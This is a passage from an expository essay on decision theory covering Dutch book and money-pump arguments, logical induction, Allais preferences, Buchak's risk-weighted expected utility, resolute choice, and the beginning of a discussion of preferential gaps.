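We can see why by imagining an opponent who picks π to minimise the bookie's expected profit. Facing this opponent is no worse for the bookie than facing the worst atom, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bookie's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where π and the agent's credence differ most, so the opponent picks the π that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

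A different limit on the stakes gives a different distance. If the bookie may stake up to $1 on each event separately, the guaranteed profit in the street example rises to 6 cents, which is the smallest total change needed to make the three credences coherent. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved the general version of this result in 2015.

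These numbers don't measure accuracy, because we can calculate them without knowing what happened on Market Street. A robot that was certain every morning that the street was clear would score a perfect 0 even if stalls blocked the street every day. The score also depends on which events we ask about, and adding events can raise it but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar apply the program to forecasts by language models.

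### Changing credences over time

So far the bookie has made all the bets at once. A diachronic Dutch book spreads them over time and exploits the way an agent revises its credences. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new credence in A to its old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) / P(E). David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

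Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.2 that there is a festival in town, and a credence of 0.5 that Market Street is blocked, given a festival. It is about to find out whether there is a festival. If there is, conditionalisation requires its new credence in "blocked" to be 0.5, but the robot plans to adopt 0.6. The bookie proceeds as follows, with figures from Talbott.

1. Before the news, the bookie sells the robot a ticket that pays 10 cents if there is a festival. The price is 2 cents.
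2. Also before the news, the bookie buys from the robot a ticket that pays $1 if the street is blocked, for 50 cents. If there is no festival, the bet is off and the robot returns the 50 cents.
3. If there is a festival, the bookie sells the robot a ticket that pays $1 if the street is blocked. The price is now 60 cents.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
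| No festival | −2¢ | 0 | no bet | −2¢ |
| Festival, street blocked | +8¢ | −50¢ | +40¢ | −2¢ |
| Festival, street clear | +8¢ | +50¢ | −60¢ | −2¢ |

With the second and third bets, the robot sells a ticket for 50 cents and buys it back for 60, so it loses 10 cents if there is a festival. The first bet spreads this loss so that the robot loses the same amount whether or not there is a festival. In general, the sure loss is the gap between the planned credence and the one conditionalisation requires, multiplied by the probability of the evidence, which here is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 cents. If the robot planned to move to a credence below 0.5, the bookie would reverse every bet. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that, conversely, an agent who plans to conditionalise is safe from such a strategy.

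The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which pieces of evidence it might receive, and that exactly one of them will be true. "Festival" and "no festival" meet this condition. Gallow (2019) stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that such assumptions are not trivial. If more than one piece of evidence could be true at once, an agent can lose money by conditionalising. Suppose a parcel is in locker A, B or C, and the robot has a credence of 1/3 in each. A clerk who knows where the parcel is will name an empty locker, either B or C. The robot will therefore learn either "not in B" or "not in C", and both are true if the parcel is in A. Conditionalising on either one raises its credence in A to 1/2. A bookie can buy a ticket from the robot for $2 that pays $6 if the parcel is in A, and sell it back for $3 after the clerk has spoken. The robot loses $1 whichever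 locker the clerk names. It would avoid this loss by conditionalising on which locker the clerk named, since the clerk names only one.

The rule also assumes that learning makes the agent certain of something. If the robot sees what might be festival flags through mist, its credence in a festival might rise only to 0.7. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, which keeps the agent's credences given each possibility and averages them, weighted by the new credence in each possibility. If the robot's credence in "blocked" is 0.5 given a festival and 0.25 given no festival, its new credence in "blocked" is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.425. A similar Dutch book argument, with some further assumptions, supports Jeffrey's rule.

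Lewis's bookie also needs to know, before the news arrives, how the robot will depart from the rule. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if an agent has no settled plan, the bookie has no strategy that guarantees a profit. *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article, therefore concludes that the argument counts only against committing in advance to a different rule. Hájek replies that a bookie could still choose the right bets by luck, and the agent would still lose. But that loss would depend on luck, because a bookie couldn't use the present credences of an agent without a plan to find those bets.

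A sensible agent can also face a sure loss over time. In Talbott's example, a woman is 99 per cent sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, and she knows that in a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner, so her credence will then be 0.1. A bookie could sell her a $1 ticket on spaghetti for 99 cents today and buy it back for 10 cents in a year. She would lose 89 cents, but she would be foolish to lower her credence now. Such Dutch books have led philosophers to look more closely at what a sure loss shows, including when they use a Dutch book against a whole theory of decision.

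### Sure gains

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* divides the Dutch book argument into three premises. The first links credences to the prices an agent should pay for bets, the second is the Dutch book theorem, and the third is that credences leading to an avoidable sure loss are irrational. Critics accept the theorem and dispute the other two premises.

Hájek's symmetry objection is that if a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the probability axioms, a possible sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to break them. If the robot sells both $1 tickets for 51 cents each instead of buying them, it collects $1.02, pays out $1 and gains 2 cents for certain. When every bet is at the agent's own fair price, any incoherent agent can make a sure gain in the same way, and no coherent agent can. Hájek calls this the "Czech Book" argument.

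Hájek's solution is that an agent should accept bets it considers better than fair, as well as bets it considers exactly fair. Suppose a coherent robot has a credence of 0.5 in "clear" and 0.5 in "not clear". If someone offers it both $1 tickets for 49 cents each, it should buy both and will gain 2 cents for certain. Coherent agents can therefore have sure gains too, and the Czech Book argument loses its force. They still can't have sure losses, because every bet a coherent agent accepts has an expected value of at least 0, so the whole set does too. A set of bets that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value.

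This restores the asymmetry but doesn't show that incoherence is bad for an agent in practice. If bookies only ever offered incoherent agents the winning side of a bet, a robot that cared only about money would be better off incoherent.

### Bets in combination

The opening example assumes that a robot willing to pay 51 cents for either ticket will pay $1.02 for both, which philosophers call the package principle. Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher reject it as a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might spend $2 on either of two gambles for the chance to buy a magazine, but he wouldn't take both and risk having to walk home. He violates the package principle, but there may be nothing wrong with his credences.

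Hájek gives a different sort of case, in which placing one bet changes the chances of winning another. He may be confident that Labour will win the election, and also that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates it when he bets on politics, so if he bets on Labour, he should be less confident that she is in a good mood.

The principle is even less plausible for infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as many pieces as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many, and she values the Garden above any amount of apple. Whatever she decides about the other pieces, she does better by taking any given piece than by leaving it, yet if she takes them all she loses the Garden. This is a problem for Dutch book arguments for extending the addition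 rule to infinitely many events.

One reply is to keep the stakes small, so that no bet puts the bus fare at risk, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small stakes. Another is to pay the bets in units of utility instead of money. An agent's utilities already reflect what the bus fare is worth to it, so an expected utility maximiser's values for such bets add up. But utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, and a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's already implies that the agent's credences can be represented as obeying the probability axioms. A Dutch book argument that relied on such a theorem would add little. The package principle is safest for an artificial agent programmed to multiply each stake by a credence and add the results, since its program makes the principle true, but the Dutch book argument is supposed to apply to every agent with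 credences.

### Refusing the bets

An incoherent agent can avoid losing money by declining to bet. Most agents never meet a bookie who knows their credences and wants to exploit them. If the robot thinks such a meeting unlikely, it has no reason to spend much effort preparing for one. If the bets are spread over time, an agent might foresee the third and turn down the first two. Skyrms replied that the bookie can adjust the bets so that the agent loses anyway. Maher answered that accepting a sure loss is not always irrational, whereas choosing a dominated act is. If every route across town has a toll, the robot is certain to lose money, but it does nothing wrong by paying.

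Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to close this gap in 1976 with a case in which the agent has to bet. The agent must announce its odds, and an opponent then chooses the stakes and who takes which side. Announcing incoherent odds to a skilful opponent would be unwise. But this conclusion is about the odds an agent should announce, which can differ from its credences.

Ramsey's own reading avoids the problem that an agent can refuse to bet. He thought that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and that the loss merely reveals this. The robot's two tickets together are worth exactly $1 whatever happens, but the robot values them at $1.02, which is a mistake even if it never buys a ticket. Brad Armendt calls this fault divided-mind inconsistency, meaning that the agent gives two different values to the same thing. This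 reading still needs the package principle, because someone who rejects the principle can deny that the robot has put any value on the pair.

David Christensen objects that Ramsey's reading places the fault in the agent's preferences instead of its beliefs. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it has no preferences that could be at fault.

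Christensen ties credences to the bets they justify, rather than to the bets an agent will make. A credence of 2/3 in rain "sanctions as fair" a bet on rain at two to one, meaning that, other things being equal, an agent with that credence should judge the bet fair. If we can tell by reasoning alone that a set of odds would let someone inflict a sure loss, the odds are defective. If a single set of beliefs sanctions defective odds, something is wrong with the beliefs. Christensen calls these steps intuitively plausible but doesn't claim they are a conclusive proof.

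Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defend a similar view, in which a credence is the betting rate that an agent considers fair. An incoherent agent then considers each bet in a set fair, although they cannot all be fair. Maher objected in 1997 that this account of fairness relies on a notion of advantage, and that Howson and Urbach fail to explain advantage without bringing back preference and utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of Christensen: beliefs sanction bets only in combination with what the agent values, and bets that are fair one at a time may not be fair together. In 2004 Christensen restricted his premise to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent and therefore in anyone. But the defect may come from combining those beliefs with a simple agent's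 preferences, in which case it wouldn't carry over to other agents.

De Finetti also had a way to criticise incoherent credences without bets. We score an agent by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 or 0) and adding the squares, so a lower score is better. The robot with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002, whether or not the street is clear. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would score 0.5 in both cases. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that credences are coherent if and only if no alternative scores better in every possible case. The alternative that scores better than the robot's credences is c*, the point that gave the bookie's stakes. Joyce has developed this idea into an argument that coherence makes beliefs more accurate. His argument needs neither the package principle nor a bookie,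 but it assumes that a score of this kind is a good measure of inaccuracy.

### Logical omniscience

In de Finetti's theorem, a sure loss is a loss in every logically possible outcome, so a coherent agent needs a credence of 1 in every logical truth it considers. Suppose a robot has 40 parcels to deliver and an exact map of the town. Whether a route of under 60 kilometres passes all 40 addresses is a mathematical question. If such a route exists but the robot hasn't found it, its credence that the route exists might reasonably be 0.5. It would then sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the route exists, and it would be certain to lose 50 cents because the route does exist.

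Hájek accepts that the argument concerns an ideal suitable for logically omniscient agents, which know every logical truth. No real agent does, because there is no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth, and even problems that a computer could solve in principle may take too long. The linear program has a similar difficulty, since the time it takes grows with the number of atoms, and 30 independent yes-or-no events already have more than a billion. The robot would have a chance of avoiding the loss if it announced a credence of 0 or 1 in the short route, but a credence of 0.5 may reflect its evidence better, so the loss in this case doesn't look like a sign of irrationality.

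*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that real reasoners could meet. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a daily market for shares in logical and mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly proves theorems and publishes them. Each trader is an efficient computer program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices. Efficient means that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

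A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far and the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed limit while the highest grows without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Andrews says the underlying principle is the same as de Finetti's, since in both cases coherence is the absence of profitable exploitation.

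A logical inductor can lose 50 cents on the short route without failing this test. It would fail if it kept repeating a mistake that a fast program could recognise. Suppose it prices one claim after another of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, but about a tenth of the digits turn out to be sevens. A trader that kept buying small amounts of these claims could make unlimited profits with limited risk. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10 cents, even before anyone has calculated the digits.

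Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. If a single trader's purchases vary smoothly with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices leave it no profit from the day's trades. For example, if the trader buys because a price is too low, the algorithm can raise that price. The algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their trades into those of one large trader. It then sets each day's prices so that this combined trader gains almost nothing. Over time the prices settle on coherent values. On any particular day, however, they may still contain contradictions that a cleverer bookie could exploit. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

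## Can an agent with inconsistent preferences be made to pay for nothing?

The first published money pump is a 1955 story by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the salary is much higher, so he pays the dean $20 to exchange contracts. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, so he pays another $20 for it. But the full professorship has still more prestige for slightly less money, so he pays a third $20 to get it back. He now holds his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

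The candidate prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Each preference makes sense alone, but together they form a cycle. Because he prefers each post by some margin, he would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to trade the post he likes less for the one he likes more. A money-pump argument is meant to show that such preferences are irrational because, in some possible situation, they would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

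### Seeing the trades coming

The candidate treats each offer as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. If he doesn't know what the dean has planned, his loss may show only that the dean knows more than he does. So for the argument to be convincing, he has to know the whole series of offers in advance. But then he can predict his later choices and take them into account when making earlier ones, which is called backward induction.

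Suppose the dean charges only for the last exchange, since one payment is enough for the argument. If the candidate held the associate contract, he would pay $20 to get the full professorship back. So accepting the second offer would leave him with a full professorship less $20. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he would refuse the second offer. This means that if he accepts the first offer, he will keep the assistant professorship, which he prefers to the full one. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

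In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against an agent who uses backward induction. The dean makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. The candidate foresees that he will accept whatever he is offered last, and working back from there, he accepts all three. However, this reasoning requires him to predict that he would choose rationally even after an irrational choice, when he might reasonably expect to choose irrationally again.

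### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this difficulty by having the dean ask for money at the start. The candidate again holds the full professorship. The dean makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the candidate accepts one.

| Node | The dean's offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing, given later choices |
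|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $20 and keep the full professorship | Full professorship less $20 | Associate professorship |
| 2 | Exchange full for associate | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship |
| 3 | Exchange full for assistant | Assistant professorship | Full professorship |

At node 3 the candidate would accept, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. So at node 2 he would be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. At node 1 he therefore chooses between a full professorship less $20 and an associate professorship. He prefers the full professorship even at that price, so he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the same contract without paying.

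He pays the $20 because he foresees that he would otherwise exchange the full professorship.

The argument doesn't need to assume that the candidate would remain rational after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing is rational at both node 1 and node 2. He would then reach node 3 still trusting himself to choose rationally, and he would take the assistant professorship. But he likes that contract less than the associate one he could have had by accepting at node 2, so refusing there wasn't rational. He would therefore accept at node 2, which means that refusing at node 1 gets him the associate professorship instead of the full professorship minus $20. Refusing at node 1 isn't rational either, so he must pay.

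If a one-cent difference never changes his preferences, however much he has already lost, a longer series of the same kind can cost him more than $1,000,000.

Dougherty's money pump in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her three one-pint trades: strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. She prefers to accept each offer, whatever she does about the other two. So she accepts all three and ends up with a pint of each flavour and less money. Dougherty admits that this works only if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she has. Her choices must also not influence each other, because if refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse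 the rest, she should refuse it.

### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump works only if the candidate's preferences stay the same. If he stopped wanting the assistant professorship once he had refused to pay, he would keep his $20. Gustafsson replies that if someone has to give up cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

The argument also needs a limit on how finely we distinguish outcomes. The candidate might say that he prefers an associate professorship to "a full professorship less $20 when I could have kept the $20", and then he could refuse at node 1. Without a limit, an agent could excuse any choice by redescribing the outcomes, as with Maurice's holidays. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, so he has to argue that it is irrational to care about having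 been money-pumped as such.

The most disputed assumption is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still be reached from that point. At node 3, the candidate can get either the full or the assistant professorship. The principle implies that he should choose between them exactly as he would if the dean had just walked in with those two contracts, even though he has refused two earlier offers and had meant to refuse this one.

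*Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that rationality isn't a matter of luck, so preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The conclusion is about what rationality requires, and it doesn't predict how likely people or AI systems are to meet a trader like the dean.

Someone might object that the candidate does nothing wrong at node 1, since he can't make his later self keep the contract. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational, given the preferences. He blames the preferences, because their cyclic structure is why the candidate can't rely on himself.

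### The Allais choices

Hardly anyone defends the candidate's cycle. Violations of Independence have more defenders, mainly because of Allais's pair of choices. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
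| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because they would rather be certain of a million than run any risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers L₁ to L₂, then

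u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If the same person prefers L₄ to L₃, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both lotteries, so under Independence they should make no difference. If we cover that column, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄.

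### A tree for violators of Independence

Suppose Ann prefers L₁ to L₂, but prefers a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million to a certain $1 million. This violates Independence, because L₁ mixes the certain $1 million, and L₂ mixes the gamble, with the same 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's tree for Independence works as follows with these lotteries.

1. Ann holds L₁, so she will get $1 million whichever ticket comes up. A trader offers to go away for $1.
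2. If she refuses, the trader waits for an announcement of whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, she collects her $1 million and nothing more happens.
3. If it is, the trader offers to exchange her $1 million for L₂'s prizes on those tickets, which give ten chances in eleven of $5 million.

Ann knows that she would accept the exchange in step 3, so refusing to pay in step 1 would give her L₂. She prefers L₁, even at a cost of $1, so she pays. She could have kept the $1 million without paying by refusing both offers.

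Other people with the Allais pattern prefer $1 million for certain to ten chances in eleven of $5 million. The trader can start them with L₄ instead. They know that if the winning ticket were between 1 and 11, they would exchange their gamble for $1 million, which would turn L₄ into L₃. They prefer L₄, so they pay to prevent the exchange.

Gustafsson has another tree that uses only the two Allais preferences. A fair coin will decide whether the agent gets L₂ or L₃. After the toss, the trader will offer to replace L₂ with L₁, or L₃ with L₄, for $2. The agent would accept either offer. But an even chance of L₁ or L₄ gives the same overall probabilities as an even chance of L₂ or L₃. Both give a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. Before the toss, the agent foresees paying $2 for no improvement in its chances, so it will pay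 the trader $1 to leave.

These trees work against agents whose preference between two options reverses when both are mixed with a third lottery. An agent can also violate Independence by becoming indifferent, like the robot that considered a 99 per cent chance of delivery today no better than a 1 per cent chance. To cover such agents, Gustafsson also assumes that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse. If an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between their mixtures with C, we can make A slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B but now prefers B's mixture to A's. The trader can exploit this reversal. This part of the argument also uses Transitivity and Completeness, and Gustafsson has a separate, more contested money pump for Completeness.

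### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak thinks the Allais preferences can be rational. Briggs (2015), reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak's theory is a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Buchak adds a third attitude to utilities and credences, the weight the agent gives to what happens in the worse states compared with the better ones.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives the formula. List the outcomes of an act f from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something later in the list. Then

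REU(f) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which it is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of an agent who avoids risk is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Suppose an act gives utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Rhoda values it at

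3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14,

whereas its expected utility is 4.8. Her figure is what we would expect from playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse result.

Rhoda can have the Allais preferences. Give $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Rhoda's value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L₃ | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
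| L₄ | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

Rhoda prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose L₂ and L₄. The 1 per cent risk of getting nothing in L₂ lowers its value to her by almost 2 per cent of the value of a million. The same 1 per cent hardly matters to her in L₃ and L₄, where she will probably get nothing anyway.

Richard Pettigrew shows how to redescribe Rhoda as an expected utility maximiser by giving each outcome a new utility that depends on the act it belongs to. In the three-outcome example, the utilities 3, 5 and 6 become 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose expected value is also 4.14. Buchak objects that the best outcome now has the lowest utility, although Rhoda would rather have it for certain than either of the others. Adding a constant to Rhoda's original utilities, which should make no difference, can also change the order of the new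 ones.

Rhoda has the same preferences as Ann. She values ten chances in eleven of $5 million at about 1.65 and a certain million at 1, yet she prefers L₁ to L₂. What she does in Ann's tree depends on how she makes choices over time. If she is myopic, she keeps her $1 in step 1 and makes the exchange in step 3, so she ends up with L₂. If she is sophisticated, she uses backward induction and pays the $1. If she is resolute, she plans to refuse both offers, sticks to her plan and keeps her $1 million without paying anything.

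Buchak discusses a similar tree from Rachael Briggs. Before Rhoda chooses between L₁ and L₂, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, and to give her a small bonus for listening. Rhoda knows that she would choose L₂ after hearing the answer. She prefers L₁ without the bonus to L₂ with it, so as a sophisticated chooser she turns down the free information and the bonus. Yet listening and then choosing L₁ would have given her both L₁ and the bonus.

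Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a better one is available whatever happens, but she denies that "listen, then choose L₁" is available to a sophisticated Rhoda. At the start Rhoda can decide only whether to listen, and the later choice belongs to a later Rhoda who will prefer L₂. If we think of an agent as a series of selves, each choosing for itself, the selves are like two people who do as well as they can individually and end up with a result that is worse for both, which is unfortunate but doesn't make either of them irrational. If we think of the agent as a single person extended over time, resolute choice is more natural, and a resolute Rhoda gets L₁ and the bonus. Briggs replies that a plan can be available even if the agent can't choose all of it at any one time.

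Gustafsson counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for what it could have kept, as the sophisticated Rhoda does in Ann's tree. Forgoing a bonus isn't enough, because even expected utility maximisers sometimes have to forgo one. For example, a trader might offer more and more money in an endless series of trades, but take everything back and charge a fee if the agent never stops. Whenever the agent stops, it would have received more by stopping later.

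Buchak could again answer that refusing both offers was never available to her. But the candidate with cyclic preferences could say the same about the dean. Her theory excludes his preferences because it gives every act a single number, but if she accepts this answer, she can't use the money pump as her reason for excluding them.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, arguing that agents who can coordinate their later choices with an earlier plan do better by their own standards than sophisticated choosers, who spend money to protect themselves from their own future decisions. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute candidate plans to refuse every offer. At node 3 he refuses the assistant professorship, although he would have taken it if he had faced that choice without a plan. He ends up with the full professorship and his $20. His refusal at node 3 violates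 Decision-Tree Separability, but McClennen saw no reason why a rational agent must obey a principle that leaves it worse off.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave another argument against separability, which was that a risk an agent has run can still matter after it has failed to come about. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. The child who loses the toss asks for another, pointing out that she prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat. She refuses, because the child has already had a chance. Under separability, earlier tosses are irrelevant, so she should toss the coin again after every toss. On Machina's view, Ann can likewise refuse the exchange in step 3, because she was choosing between whole lotteries, and the 89 tickets that didn't come up were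 part of them.

A defender of the axioms can say that the mother cares about fairness. A treat won in a fair toss is then a different outcome from a treat given as a favour, and her preferences satisfy Independence once we describe the outcomes fully. This seems right for the mother, but it is less clear what Ann could care about in the same way, apart from the risk itself.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice after asking how a plan could change what the agent does later. If the candidate still prefers the assistant professorship at node 3, all things considered, keeping to the plan means choosing against his preference. McClennen can say that the plan saves him $20, which made it a good way to get what he wanted at node 1. But at node 3 nobody will charge him $20 if he abandons the plan, so it is no longer a good way to get what he wants.

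Adopting the plan might change his preferences, so that he no longer wants the assistant professorship. Gustafsson replies, as before, that the original preferences were then at fault. Or the plan might make him unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, who can usually feel that they are free to change their minds. An artificial agent might be able to lock in its later choices, but that would be an extra option at the start, and the trader could choose a situation in which using it costs more than $20.

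The remaining possibility is that the candidate cares about keeping to his plans. He prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, but he would rather keep to his plan and get the full professorship than abandon it and get the assistant one. Gustafsson considers this irrational because by node 3 the reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and having made it is not in itself a reason to carry it out. He argues that wanting to avoid being money-pumped is irrational for a similar reason, since the chance to keep the money is by then a sunk cost.

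He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which does not restrict what an agent may care about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow a robot to want parcels to get lost, so it is hard to see why they should forbid it to care about keeping to its plans. The money-pump argument for Independence therefore depends on a judgement about which concerns are reasonable, and people who share Machina's view of risk will not accept that judgement.

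Resolute choice may also weaken the case for Buchak's theory. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, risk-weighted expected utility recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. Suppose Rhoda is offered an even chance of gaining 10 units of utility or losing 5. She values the bet at −5 + 0.5² × 15 = −1.25 and refuses it. But if she considers a hundred such bets as a single plan, and the utilities add up, the gains and losses largely even out. She then values the plan at about 208, not far below its expected utility of 250, and accepts it. Rhoda could avoid this result by considering each bet separately. Thoma responds that a theory this permissive about how agents frame their decisions can't be said to describe a steady attitude to risk.

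### Continuity

Gustafsson claims only that his argument for Continuity is "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar violates Continuity, as do those who refuse Fishburn's gamble at any odds. Suppose she is about to receive two bars, with a tiny chance of dying instead. There is some fixed amount she would pay to remove the risk, however small it was. A trader can therefore collect that amount for a change that is almost certain to make no difference.

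But she has paid for a little safety, which is what she cares about most, so she hasn't paid for nothing. Gustafsson has to assume that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept. Under his assumption, a robot that puts pedestrian safety absolutely before speed would be irrational, since it would accept a fixed delay to remove any risk to pedestrians, however small.

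A result in Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009) suggests that no true money pump for Continuity exists. The paper considers agents who accept any trade that seems to them at least as good as refusing, without looking ahead. A series of trades counts as a money pump if it brings the agent back to what it would have had without trading and the agent strictly preferred making at least one of the trades to refusing it, so that the trader could have charged for it. Some of the lotteries may be drawn between trades, as in Ann's tree. For agents with complete and transitive preferences, Armstrong proves that no such series exists if and only if they satisfy Independence.

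Armstrong at first assumed Continuity as well, but later noticed that he could drop it if he replaced Independence with a condition he calls Independence II:

If pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)D, then A ≻ B or C ≻ D.

If one lottery is better than another, at least one of its parts must be better than the corresponding part. Any agent that violates Independence also violates this condition, so the trader can exploit it whether or not its preferences are continuous. Armstrong warned that without Continuity, some agents might satisfy Independence but violate this condition, which would leave them open to exploitation too.

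This worry is unnecessary for agents with transitive preferences. Suppose A is no better than B, and C is no better than D. By Independence, pA + (1 − p)C is no better than pB + (1 − p)C, which is no better than pB + (1 − p)D. By Transitivity, the first of these lotteries is no better than the last, as Independence II requires. The proof doesn't use Continuity. So although the robot that puts pedestrian safety first violates Continuity, no series of trades it would accept can make it pay for what it already had.

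## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

Robert Aumann called Completeness, the requirement to rank any two options, "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. If he was right to doubt it, other axioms lose support too. Gustafsson (2016) argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. His later arguments for Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness.

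### Indifference and preferential gaps

A standard example compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. Suppose Maya has an offer for each and prefers neither. She may be indifferent, as most people are between two $10 bills. Or she may have a preferential gap, meaning that she ranks neither offer at least as high as the other.

To find out whether Maya is indifferent or has a gap, we can improve one offer slightly. If she were indifferent, an extra $20 from the law firm would make her prefer the law contract. If she still has no preference, she has a gap. Even then, she might choose law without hesitation for an extra $1 million.

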